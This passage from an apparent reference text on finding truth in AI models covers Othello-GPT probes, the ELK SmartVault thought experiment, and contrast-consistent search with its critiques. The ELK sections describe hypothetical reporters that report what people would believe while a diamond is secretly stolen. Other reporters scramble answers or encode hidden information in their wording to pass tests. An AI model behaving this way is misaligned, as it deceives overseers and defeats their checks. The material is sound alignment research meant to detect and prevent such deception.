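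Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for each square that indicates whether the last move flipped its disc. Subtracting it changed the predicted moves in roughly the expected way, with 0.49 errors compared with 1.69. A disc that has just been flipped belongs to the player who has just moved, so it is always "theirs" unless the opponent then misses a turn. The direction for flipped discs is therefore what this reference calls a part, because it matches some cases of "theirs" and misses the rest.

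The same board has at least one other accurate description. A linear probe needs 192 directions, one for each combination of the 64 squares and three labels. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, replaced them with a vector for each square, a vector for each label and a matrix, computed from the activation, that records which label goes with which square. This probe also reached 99 per cent accuracy, with a little over half as many parameters as the linear probe. The 192 directions can be calculated from the new probe, and edits based on either description left almost no errors.

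So it matters little which of these someone calls the network's representation of "black". The relative and colour schemes carry the same information once the turn is known, and the rules determine whose turn it is. If a researcher mistook "mine" for "black", the readings would be wrong on the next move, and comparing them with the actual board would reveal the mistake.

The same kind of check could make a finer distinction, between "belongs to the player about to move" and "belongs to the player of the odd-numbered moves, or of the even-numbered ones". Nanda and colleagues assigned the labels by whether the move number was odd or even. The two concepts agree until a player misses a turn and the list of moves leaves this out, after which the move number no longer shows whose turn it is. Positions after a missed turn are therefore disagreement cases, and the rules supply the correct label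 for each.

### Other networks

Networks of different designs can learn to play legal Othello, but the evidence that they represent the board in the same way is mixed. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, T5 and Llama 2. After training on the full set of random games, all seven made illegal predictions less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Yuan and Søgaard then fitted linear maps between the final-layer activations of pairs of models and found similarities of 69 to 97 per cent after the mapping.

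These scores are weaker evidence than they look. The models were trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still made illegal predictions 27 to 38 per cent of the time, so their activations are unlikely to have represented the board reliably. The comparison also lacked a chance baseline, and it used whole activations, so a high score does not show whether two models share the relative labels.

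Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, tested the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty" by training networks on variants of Othello with different rules. Linear probes could read all three labels in every variant. In the networks that learned two games at once, directions found for one game could be used to edit the network's representation of the other game's board nearly as well as that game's own directions.

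In one pair of games, the second was ordinary Othello with the move symbols scrambled. The directions for the same square and label in the two games had a similarity of 0.03, no higher than chance. After Chawla and colleagues rotated one set of directions to fit the other, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for shuffled directions fitted in the same way. A single network therefore held the same kind of board in two encodings that looked unrelated before the rotation. Because a fitted map can produce a similarity of 0.68 even with shuffled directions, the missing chance level in the earlier study matters.

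The training data also matter. Li and colleagues trained a second network on a much smaller set of championship games. It made illegal predictions about 5 per cent of the time, and even the non-linear probes were wrong on at least 9 per cent of squares. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites a finding by Vafa and colleagues that a network trained on championship games does not treat identical boards as the same state. It may predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same position.

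The relative labels seem common in networks that represent the board well. Nanda says Haoxing Du observed the same thing in networks that play Go. A rule that picked the variable shared by many networks would therefore pick "mine", although the word to be matched was "black", and connecting the two took knowledge of the game.

### What is missing for truth

Truth and belief are related in the same way as the two labelling schemes. Let *f* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *b* be 1 if people believe the statement and −1 if they reject it. Let *e* be 1 where people are right and −1 where they are wrong. Then *b = e · f* and *f = e · b*, so anyone who knows *e* can convert a variable for belief into a variable for truth. In Othello the rules give *t*. No rule gives *e* for a question that people cannot check, and finding out where people are wrong is one of the main reasons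 to look for a truth variable.

The two quantities also change sign at different rates. The turn changes after almost every move, so the linear probes for colour did visibly badly, which was a clue that the labels did not suit the network. In the earlier illustration with 1,000 statements, belief and truth differed on only 20, so a researcher would see no reason in the score of a variable for belief to look for another one.

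Edits to a language model's representations are also harder to grade. The rules of Othello give the legal moves for any board, including boards that no game can reach, but nobody has a comparable list of what a language model should write if its estimate of some fact were different. A model trained to predict human writing might well respond more to a change in what it represents people as believing than to a change in its own estimate.

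A network needs only the board to predict legal moves in Othello, and Nanda warns that no single world model is sufficient for language in the same way. Othello-GPT learned from random legal games in which no player was ever mistaken about the board, so a separate variable for the players' beliefs would not have improved its predictions. A language model, however, predicts better with a variable for what writers believe.

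## A diamond in a vault: reporting the facts or reporting what people would think

In Othello, the rules determine the correct label for every square. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a situation where people cannot supply correct labels for the questions that matter most.

The thought experiment concerns the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and machines. An AI system operates the machines. It relies on a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage that model scores highly.

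Some sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow. Such a sequence might replace the diamond with a fake, or cover the lens with a picture of the diamond, and the predicted footage would look as good as if the diamond were safe. Extra cameras would help only until the search found a sequence that made their footage look right too.

The predictor can predict such footage correctly only if something in its computation reflects the tampering, because the camera no longer shows the room. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a reporter, a second network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They require correct answers only to clear questions, so the reporter doesn't have to classify borderline cases, such as whether an object built atom by atom counts as a strawberry.

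### Two reporters with the same training record

The obvious way to train the reporter is to use questions that people can answer confidently. For example, a weak AI system could operate the vault, so that any tampering would be clumsy and easy to see. The hope is that if the reporter answers these questions correctly, it will also answer the hard ones correctly.

To show how this can fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor is a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities, which infers the variables it cannot observe from those it can. They assume that people also reason with a Bayes net, but one with different variables. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person has one for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The direct translator computes the person's variable from the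 predictor's variables by finding the points that contain the diamond and checking which place they belong to. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
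| A thief takes it in full view | The theft | No | No |
| A thief takes it, then hangs a crooked photograph over the lens | The theft, then the photograph | No | No |
| A thief feeds flawless false footage to the camera and takes it | The diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contain cases like the first three rows, on which the two reporters agree. The reporters disagree on the last row, but people would label it incorrectly, so adding it to the training data would only reward the simulator.

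Any systematic mistake in the training labels also favours the simulator, as in the earlier example with 1,000 statements. Christiano and colleagues think some remedies are promising, such as penalising an answer only when a person is confident that another is clearly better. They are more concerned that training could produce the simulator even if every label is correct.

### More capable labellers

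Christiano and colleagues test each remedy in a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a world in which the method produces a bad reporter. The breaker's world must be possible but need not be likely, because the researchers want a method that works however the predictor turns out. A counterexample therefore does not show that a method would usually fail.

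One proposal is to let a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer answers incorrectly, while the translator answers correctly. But a reporter could instead imitate an ideal observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. It would match the operator's labels and still miss an attack using physics that no person understands.

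AI assistants could teach the labellers that physics. This could fail because training a network may take fewer resources than gaining the same knowledge by doing science. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take far fewer resources to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. With similar resources, the assisted labellers would then know less than the predictor represents, and a reporter could imitate them.

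The builder's last attempt of this kind is to search directly for the change to people's picture of the world that most improves their predictions. But the resulting picture may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it would predict the footage very well but, like Wentworth's engineer, would not know how to use it to answer the question.

### Penalties on complexity and computation

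If better labels cannot separate the two reporters, the training method has to favour the translator in some other way. One option is to choose the reporter *r* that minimises

*L(r) + λP(r)*,

where *L(r)* measures its errors on the training questions, *P(r)* is a penalty and *λ* sets the penalty's weight. If both reporters answer every training question correctly, the one with the lower penalty wins.

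A penalty on complexity may favour the translator when the predictor is small but the simulator when it is very large. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, so its complexity depends only on people. The translator only has to specify where each concept is in the predictor, but its complexity grows with the predictor. Suppose a description of human reasoning takes 1,000,000 bits. The translator might take 100,000 bits for a small predictor with variables much like ours, and 3,000,000 bits for a very large one that works with atoms or fields.

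A penalty on computation time has a better chance. To answer even one question, the simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning about the world, while the translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. But the penalty can fail if human reasoning is easy to imitate on the training set. The simulator's running time is then fixed, while the translator may have to search a predictor with 10¹³ variables. Harder training questions would help only if the translator could answer them with less computation than the simulator. An encrypted message, for instance, would be too hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues think a clever dataset might still give the translator a large enough advantage, but they leave the question open.

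They also consider penalising a reporter for using variables that the predictor computes late. The predictor has to work out that a thief takes the diamond before it can work out the final footage, so the translator should be able to answer earlier than a reporter that relies on the footage. This can fail if a thief first tampers with the camera so well that no one will ever notice, and only then decides whether to steal the diamond. The predictor can then work out what people will believe before it can work out whether the diamond is safe. A reporter could say "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. It would answer earlier than the translator, but its answer would be wrong if the thief steals the diamond.

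Another penalty applies to reporters that work with many different predictors. The simulator needs only the footage, so it should work with almost any predictor, while the translator depends on the details of one. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by checking for the expected predictor and producing nonsense for any other. The check adds little complexity if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation of many atoms under a few physical laws might. Penalising contradictions between answers to different inputs could fail in a similar way, because a reporter might learn to give false answers that are consistent with each other. Researchers have since used logical consistency to search for truth in real language models.

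### Rewards for answers that vary

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for further ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, though most proposals explored approaches it had already considered.

Several entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state. If the footage is identical whether the diamond is safe or stolen, the simulator gives the same answer in both cases, while the translator gives different answers.

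The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed. Suppose a person who saw the footage would estimate a 1 per cent chance of a hidden theft. The reporter scrambles the predictor's activations into a number between 0 and 1, and reports a theft if the number is below 0.01. In effect, it picks one of the possible worlds that fit the footage, with the probabilities a person would assign. Its answers change with the predictor's state but are unrelated to whether there was a theft. People are nearly certain of the answers to the training questions, so the scrambling rarely causes an error there.

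Other entrants proposed rewarding the reporter for answers that helped a second model reconstruct the predictor's activations. Scrambled answers would be of little use to a second model with limited computing power. But a reporter could hide information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people cannot check. Strictly limiting the wording and requiring consistent answers would block the simplest codes, but the reporter might still encode information in its choice among consistent stories, including whether a story involves tampering. The Alignment Research Center considered it a substantial extra assumption that a bad reporter could do this, and gave prizes to proposals that failed only in this way.

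Researchers could also test a reporter by altering the predictor's state just enough to change the answer to one question, rerunning the rest of the computation and asking people whether the other answers still make sense. The vault has no equivalent of Othello's rules for grading the result, so people can only judge whether it is plausible. A reporter could pass this test without reporting the facts. It would monitor one small part of the activations, treat any change there as a coded description of the altered situation, and answer as a person who had been told about that situation would. The smallest edit that changes the answer is an edit to this code, so researchers would make that edit and the other answers would still make sense.

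Training several reporters independently and choosing the answer they agree on does not help either. If training tends to produce simulators, the simulators will agree with one another and outnumber any translators.

### When the predictor already contains a model of people

In most of these counterexamples, the reporter has to build its own model of human reasoning. The problem is harder if the predictor already contains one. In the example above, describing human reasoning took 1,000,000 bits. If the reporter can instead find and use the predictor's model with only 20,000 bits, the simulator is simpler than even the 100,000-bit translator for the small predictor. A complexity penalty that worked when the predictor had no such model then selects the wrong reporter.

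How much computation time the reporter saves depends on what the predictor has already computed. If people appear in the footage and the predictor has computed what they will believe, the reporter can use that result almost immediately. If the predictor only has a general ability to model people, the reporter still has to apply it to someone who watches the footage and answers the question. Reusing that ability saves parameters but not necessarily time. Christiano and colleagues note a related risk that letting the reporter share parameters with the predictor may bias training towards imitating people.

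If engineers kept people out of the training data, a predictor of vault footage might not form a model of human belief, and this version of the problem would not arise. They could hardly do that with a language model, which learns from human writing. Instead, they could penalise a reporter for relying on a small part of the predictor, in case that part is the model of people. But the penalty could fail if the model of people is spread across the network, or if the reporter reads many other activations without using them in its answer.

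The translator can also become simpler. If "diamond" is a natural abstraction, the predictor may have a variable for the diamond's location, and finding it might also take about 20,000 bits. Neither penalty would then distinguish much between the two reporters, and a few systematic errors in the labels could determine which one training selects. In this case, the natural abstraction hypothesis removes the translator's disadvantage but does not give it an advantage.

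### Making the teacher's answers come true

One objection from logic is that an honest translator may not be enough. Such a translator connects the words in a question to things in the predictor, checks whether the sentence is true under that connection, and reports the result unchanged. Logicians call the connection an interpretation, and a sentence is true or false only relative to one. Training rewards any interpretation that makes the teacher's answers true.

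The translator could connect "the diamond" to the predictor's variable for the image of a diamond in the footage, and "on the pedestal" to the position of that image. Every answer in the training data would still be true under this interpretation. If a thief supplied flawless fake footage, the translator would output "the diamond is on the pedestal", which would also be true by the same interpretation. Quine's example involves a similar choice between rabbits and rabbit parts, but here the wrong interpretation would conceal a theft.

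Gödel's completeness theorem gives the objection some further support. It implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has an interpretation that makes them all true, and the usual proofs show how to construct one. A reporter might do something similar by predicting the teacher's answer and then assembling an interpretation to fit it. The support is limited because the theorem allows a free choice of the objects that the words refer to, while a reporter has to find them in the predictor. Still, a large network contains many things that the words could refer to.

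Asking more questions and penalizing complexity should eliminate arbitrary wrong interpretations, such as connecting "diamond" to the predictor's variables for eggs, because diamonds and eggs do not behave alike for long. These methods do not eliminate the interpretation that connects "diamond" to the image in the footage, because that image matches the diamond in every case that people can label. The objection does not apply to the direct translator in the report, which uses the intended correspondence by definition. But that definition means that honesty is not a rule for finding the direct translator.

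A more constructive reply is that interpretability researchers could label parts of the predictor and train the reporter on those labels. The reporter's training would then depend on the predictor's structure as well as on events in the vault, although the reporter would copy the researchers' mistakes. The researchers might make fewer mistakes if they followed each internal concept from the point in training where it first appeared. The Alignment Research Center raises a problem with a similar plan, in which engineers train a series of reporters for gradually more complex predictors. A predictor may acquire an entirely new way of predicting, and adding a simulator for the new part may be easier than translating it.

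*ELK Thought Dump*, an online essay, compares the problem to that of the radical interpreter in philosophy, who has all the information needed to work out what a language means but does not yet understand it. The interpreter could check sentences against the physical facts, but the people training the reporter cannot do that in the cases they are most worried about.

### Whether a solution would prove too much

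A different argument, which its proponents present as a step towards an impossibility result, starts by assuming that the problem has a solution. Suppose a procedure takes a predictor and a finite set of labelled cases from an easy set *E₀*, and produces a reporter. The reporter is guaranteed never to output "yes" when the true answer is "no", and to output "yes" in at least one case outside *E₀*.

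Since a "yes" is always correct, engineers can add the new cases to the easy set and run the procedure again:

*E₁ = E₀ ∪ {cases where the first reporter says "yes"}*.

They can repeat this as long as they keep finding predictors that compute something useful for the question. If they always can, the process can continue until it covers every case. A finite set of simple examples would then be enough to determine how a concept applies in situations nobody had imagined.

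The proponents find this implausible because extending a concept to new cases can depend on what people value. Suppose surgery turned a dog into its exact mirror image. Its organs would look normal, but it would starve because its body could not use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, however, would be as good as the original. To apply both "healthy dog" and "diamond in the vault" correctly, the procedure would apparently need information about what people want from dogs and diamonds, which the labelled cases did not contain.

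Critics reply that the argument begins with cases where the question has a clear answer and ends with cases where the question's meaning is in doubt. When the meaning is in doubt, a reporter could say "ambiguous", and a planner could keep to actions that clearly leave the diamond safe. The set of easy cases might also stop growing at some natural limit. Many hidden thefts are clear cases that people cannot see, and those are the ones the SmartVault's owner cares about. The proponents answer that knowing where to stop also requires knowledge of human values, since someone who had never heard of mirror-image biology would see no reason to stop at the dog.

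The argument also depends heavily on its guarantees. Its proponents do not show that the process reaches every case, and each round may add only one case. They suspect that a weaker safety guarantee would lead to the same result, but errors would then accumulate. If each round had a 99 per cent chance of adding no false "yes", 100 rounds would have only about a 37 per cent chance of adding none. The argument is a good reason to doubt any method that promises perfect answers without limit, but it does not count against a method that extends reliable answers to ordinary hidden thefts.

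### From answers to explanations

In 2021, Christiano gave about a 50 per cent chance that the problem has a solution that works in the worst case, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year. He and his colleagues were no longer sure there was any fundamental difficulty, because several of their penalties dealt with the simplest version of the human simulator.

The Alignment Research Center later turned to a different approach. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts from the predictor's forecast that the diamond will appear to remain in the vault. Researchers would look for an explanation of how the predictor arrives at that forecast in ordinary cases, then check whether the same explanation applied in a new case with the same forecast. If someone had replaced the camera's signal, the forecast would have a different cause, even though the footage looked the same.

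This approach avoids having to choose between the two reporters, but it needs a precise definition of an explanation, which the Alignment Research Center did not yet have. The center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the work into defining explanations, finding sufficiently specific ones, and checking whether a particular forecast arises for the explained reason. It names the second task as the main technical risk, because there is no simple intuitive argument that it is feasible. Even if all three tasks succeeded, a warning would not always mean a theft, because a new and harmless way of protecting the diamond could also produce the usual footage for an unusual reason.

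## Searching for truth by its logical consistency

The methods for training the vault's reporter mostly relied on answers from people, so the reporter could learn people's mistakes. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a search that needs no such answers. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, so they looked for a direction in a language model's activations that satisfies this rule. They expected few of the model's other features to satisfy it.

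### Contrast-consistent search

The method, contrast-consistent search, starts from a set of yes-or-no questions. Researchers write each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" (*x⁺*) and once with the answer "No" (*x⁻*), to form a contrast pair. For "Are cats mammals?", *x⁺* is true and *x⁻* is false.

The model processes both texts, and the researchers record the activations *φ(x⁺)* and *φ(x⁻)*. The most obvious difference between them comes from the last word, so the researchers subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts, *μ⁺*, from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts:

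*φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺* and *φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻*.

This normalisation removes any difference that is the same in every pair, but not one that varies between pairs. Suppose one entry of the activation is 1 after "Yes" and −1 after "No", with the signs swapped in a tenth of pairs. The average after "Yes" is 0.8, so normalisation turns 1 into 0.2 and −1 into −1.8. The average after "No" is −0.8, so −1 becomes −0.2 and 1 becomes 1.8. The sign of the entry still shows which word came last in nine cases out of ten.

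A linear probe then turns each normalised activation into a probability that the text is true, *p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b)*. Here *θ* is a direction, *b* is a constant, and *σ* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts *θ* and *b* to minimise the sum of two terms, averaged over the questions:

- Consistency: *[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²*
- Confidence: *min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²*

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make it zero by giving every text a probability of 0.5, so the confidence term adds a penalty unless one of the two probabilities is close to zero. For example, if *p(x⁺)* is 0.9 and *p(x⁻)* is 0.2, the consistency term is 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. The probe's final answer is the average of *p(x⁺)* and *1 − p(x⁻)*, which is 0.85 here and counts as "Yes".

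The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", because a probe that gets every answer wrong can have as low a loss as one that gets every answer right. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues tried both ends and kept the more accurate one, which takes one bit from the labels. They also describe a way to avoid using the labels. If the probe puts "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain" on opposite sides, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The side where the probe puts that combined statement is the false side.

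Burns and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search on ten datasets and six language models. They left one model out of the averages because its training had covered most of the datasets. The method's probes were right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer, and 83.7 per cent for probes trained with labels. The method therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between the models' own answers and the probes trained with labels. Its probes usually worked on datasets other than the one they were trained on, so they were not just picking up quirks of a single task.

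Burns and colleagues also put absurd question-and-answer examples before the questions. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1 to 83.8. This is weak evidence that the method still works when a model's output is false, because the examples hardly affected most of the other models, and examples with correct answers had much the same effect as those with wrong ones.

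All these scores measure agreement with answers that people already know, and on such questions a variable for truth and a variable for common belief get nearly the same score. Burns accepted this. He suspected that the models of 2022 represented only something like what a person would say is true, and that more capable models would have a separate variable for the facts.

### A short list of candidates

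Burns argued that researchers could isolate the right variable in such a model. The argument starts from the claim that a model consistently represents only a few truth-like features, meaning features that obey the rules of logic as truth does. On a random question, it may help a model to represent whether an answer is true and whether people would think so, but it would rarely help to represent what Bill Gates would think unless the text mentioned him.

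Researchers could then list these features by running the search repeatedly, each time looking for a feature with a low loss that was uncorrelated with those already found. Burns expected the list to include the model's own representation of what is true. A good predictor that has just read a series of correct answers to questions beyond human knowledge should predict that the next answer will also be correct, which requires it to represent what is correct. He put the chance that future models would represent truth in this way, or that engineers could easily make them do so, at 75 to 80 per cent.

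Choosing one item from a list of *N* takes log₂ *N* bits of information. Burns expected a list of two to eight features, which would require one to three bits, and thought that even ten bits, for a list of 1,024, would be manageable. He proposed two tests to supply this information.

One test to separate the model's own view from its representation of human opinion would use questions that only a superhuman system could answer. The feature for human opinion should give a probability of about 0.5, because people do not know the answers, while the feature for the model's view should give a probability near 0 or 1.

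This works only if the rival is a feature for people who know the limits of their knowledge. A feature for astrologers' views would also produce confident readings on questions that nobody can settle. A reading of 0.5 is ambiguous too, because it can come from inconsistency in the probe, whether or not anyone knows the answer. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, reports that trained probes often rate both texts in a pair as true, or both as false, which makes the average 0.5.

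The other test is for a model that represents both its own view and what a deceptive AI system would say. Suppose researchers have found both features but cannot tell which is which. The deceptive system lies exactly where the two disagree. Burns conjectured that the simulated system has to keep track of when it lies, so the disagreements should be easier to predict from the representations behind the deceptive feature than from those behind the honest one. Since the list of disagreements is the same whichever feature is the honest one, the test depends on separating the representations behind the two features, which may be hard when both are in the same network.

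One reader objected that this argument depends little on the absence of labels. If truth lies along a single direction, it is far simpler than most of the ways a reporter could cheat, so a probe trained on labels with a penalty on complexity should find it too. The reader thought truth was more likely than not to be this simple, at least for some time after models surpass people. But if common belief also lies along a direction, the penalty does not help the probe tell it from truth.

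### Two theorems about the loss

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) disputed that consistency singles out knowledge. They proved (Theorem 1) that for any feature *h* that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, the probe with *p(x⁺) = h(q)* and *p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)* has the lowest possible loss, and its final answer to each question is *h(q)*.

The questions "Are cats mammals?" and "Is Paris in France?" are enough to show why. The answer to both is "Yes". Let *h* be 1 if the question mentions a city.

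| Text | Probe for truth | Probe for "mentions a city" |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Are cats mammals? No | 0 | 1 |
| Is Paris in France? Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Is Paris in France? No | 0 | 0 |

For the question about cats, the city probe's consistency term is *[0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0* and its confidence term is *min{0, 1}² = 0*. For the question about Paris, the terms are *[1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0* and *min{1, 0}² = 0*. Its total loss is zero, like the truth probe's, but it gets one of the two answers wrong. Reversing its sign only changes which answer is wrong. The same substitution works for any number of questions and any way of dividing them into two groups.

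Theorem 2 extends the result to imperfect probes. For any probe and any set of yes-or-no answers, there is another probe that gives those answers and has exactly the same loss. The new probe replaces each probability *p* with *1 − p* on every question where the original probe's answer differs from the chosen one. For example, if the original probabilities for such a question's pair are 0.8 and 0.3, the new ones are 0.2 and 0.7.

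This theorem uses a corrected confidence term. The original term rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1, so it is 0.09 before this change and 0.04 after it. The corrected version, *min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}²*, is 0.04 in both cases.

The theorems show that these probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. On the training data, linearity is a weak restriction, because a direction in a space of 1,024 dimensions can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred questions. It matters more on new questions, where a probe fitted to an arbitrary labelling would fail. In practice, the serious alternatives to truth are other features that the model represents, and the loss does not favour truth over any of them.

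Adding logical rules would eliminate some of these rivals. If one statement is true and another false, joining them with "and" gives a false statement, and joining them with "or" gives a true one. The feature "mentions a city" fails this test, because if either statement mentions a city, both combined statements do too. But any coherent person's beliefs pass it, and a capable model can simulate what other people believe. This is Farquhar and colleagues' main reason for expecting later methods to have the same problem.

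### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues then tested which features contrast-consistent search finds in practice. They used the 11-billion-parameter model T5-11B from the original study, a version of it trained to follow instructions, and the larger Chinchilla-70B. They compared the search with two standard methods that ignore consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the line along which the differences within pairs vary most, and k-means sorts those differences into two clusters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds.

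In one experiment, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of both texts in each pair. With Chinchilla, every unsupervised method fell to chance accuracy (50 per cent) on the reviews. PCA, k-means and many of the 50 consistency probes instead separated the texts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed" with perfect accuracy. The activations still contained the information about the reviews, but it was less prominent.

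Another experiment used a more realistic distraction than a random word at the end of the text. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave a randomly chosen opinion from her on each review. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's actual sentiment poorly. With the instruction-tuned model, mentioning her opinion once had little effect, but repeating it several times produced a similar pattern.

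The prompt's wording makes this result less damaging than it looks. Each text first states that everyone copies Alice, then ends with a speaker who says "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". A model should therefore use Alice's opinion to predict the speaker's answer. Farquhar and colleagues do not know whether the probe tracks her opinion. It might only detect whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word after "I think it is". These two readings are rivals in this reference's sense because they agree on every text in the experiment.

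A further experiment avoided this problem by not stating Alice's opinion. The task was to choose the topic of a passage, such as a company or an animal, and the prompt contained three worked examples. In the altered version, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, and the prompt explained that she dislikes capitalism. Half of the test passages were about companies. The researchers used the other half to set the sign of each probe, so that a probe that followed Alice's answers would be wrong on the company passages.

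With Chinchilla, almost half of the 50 consistency probes matched Alice's answer when the text was about a company, though the probes did well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting values, so chance determined whether a researcher got a probe for the topic or one for Alice's answer. PCA and k-means mostly identified the correct topic. The instruction-tuned model also gave accurate probes with both versions of the prompt, and the results for the original T5 were hard to interpret. This experiment comes closest to testing whether a probe finds truth or belief, but its clearest result comes from one method on one model.

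Farquhar and colleagues also tried prompts that a researcher might choose with no intent to distract the probe. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with a misconception. The probes for Chinchilla had poor accuracy with a plain prompt, but improved when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths. A probe for the model's own view of the facts should not need this instruction.

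PCA and contrast-consistent search also agreed with each other more often than their separate accuracies would predict. In the original study, the PCA variant scored 70.1 per cent, about one point less than the full method. This suggests that the consistency rule adds little and that most of the success comes from the contrast pairs, which make truth a prominent difference between two nearly identical texts.

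### Few features or many directions

Farquhar and colleagues disagree with Burns that the list is short. They expect it to be long, since a model that predicts text from the internet would benefit from features for superstitions and for the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people. Their experiments do not settle this, because the experiments put Alice in the prompt, and Burns's claim was about features that a model represents on every question. But that restriction makes the claim less useful. Real texts have authors and quote people, and a search over such texts could find the views of any of them.

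To list candidate directions, Roger ran contrast-consistent search 20 times on the same model, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 runs. On UnifiedQA, excluding the first direction lowered it from 92 to 91 per cent. Combinations of these directions often worked too. If each of the 20 can be in or out of a combination, there are 2²⁰ possibilities, or about a million. Roger therefore concluded that picking the right one would take at least 20 bits of information, rather than the three Burns had hoped for.

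One of the method's developers replied that directions that sort statements the same way should count as one. Another of Roger's results supports this view. He removed each activation's component along a single direction, the difference between the average activation for true statements and the average for false ones. After that, neither contrast-consistent search nor a probe trained with labels did better than chance.

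A toy example shows how 20 directions can depend on one. Suppose true statements have the activation (1, 1) and false ones (−1, −1). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, and each separates the two groups perfectly. The difference between the two groups' averages lies along (1, 1), and removing each activation's component in that direction leaves (0, 0) for every statement.

The two entries could be copies of one variable. On a dataset where people are always right, the first could equally be the model's estimate of the facts and the second its model of what people believe, and the calculation would be the same. Roger's experiment therefore shows that there are many directions, but not whether there are many variables. To find out, researchers would have to compare the 20 probes on statements about which people are wrong.

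Roger also tested untrained probes with random directions. They averaged 75 per cent accuracy on some easy datasets, partly because the sign of each probe is chosen so that accuracy is never below 50 per cent. The method's author pointed out that going from 75 to 95 per cent still removes four fifths of the errors. On new questions, however, a trained probe's loss was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that assigns every text a probability of 0.4. The probes were often accurate without being consistent, even though the method is supposed to find truth by its consistency. Levinstein and Herrmann, in a 2023 paper cited by Farquhar and colleagues, likewise found that the method sometimes learned features uncorrelated with truth, although its loss is lower when a statement and its negation get opposite answers.

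Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, tried to fix the normalisation step. They sort the contrast pairs into clusters and subtract a separate average for each cluster. If the bananas and the sheds form separate clusters, this removes the difference between them. But the method removes a distraction only if it shows up as clusters, and truth could also show up as clusters and be removed.

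### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a paper with Burns among its authors, replaced the search for a direction with a search for a whole set of labels. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, depends mainly on mutual predictability. It hides one label at a time, shows the model the other labelled examples and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. For a labelled dataset *D*, the score is

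*U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)*,

where *yᵢ* is the label of example *xᵢ*, *I(D)* counts contradictions between labels, and *α* sets the balance between the two parts. The contradictions are simple ones, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct.

The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it labels or relabels one example, resolves any contradictions and keeps the change if the score rises. It occasionally accepts a lower score to avoid getting stuck. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on the finished labels. The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with that of contrast-consistent search and of fine-tuning on labels from outside the model.

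| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence maximisation | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct answers) |
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct answers) |
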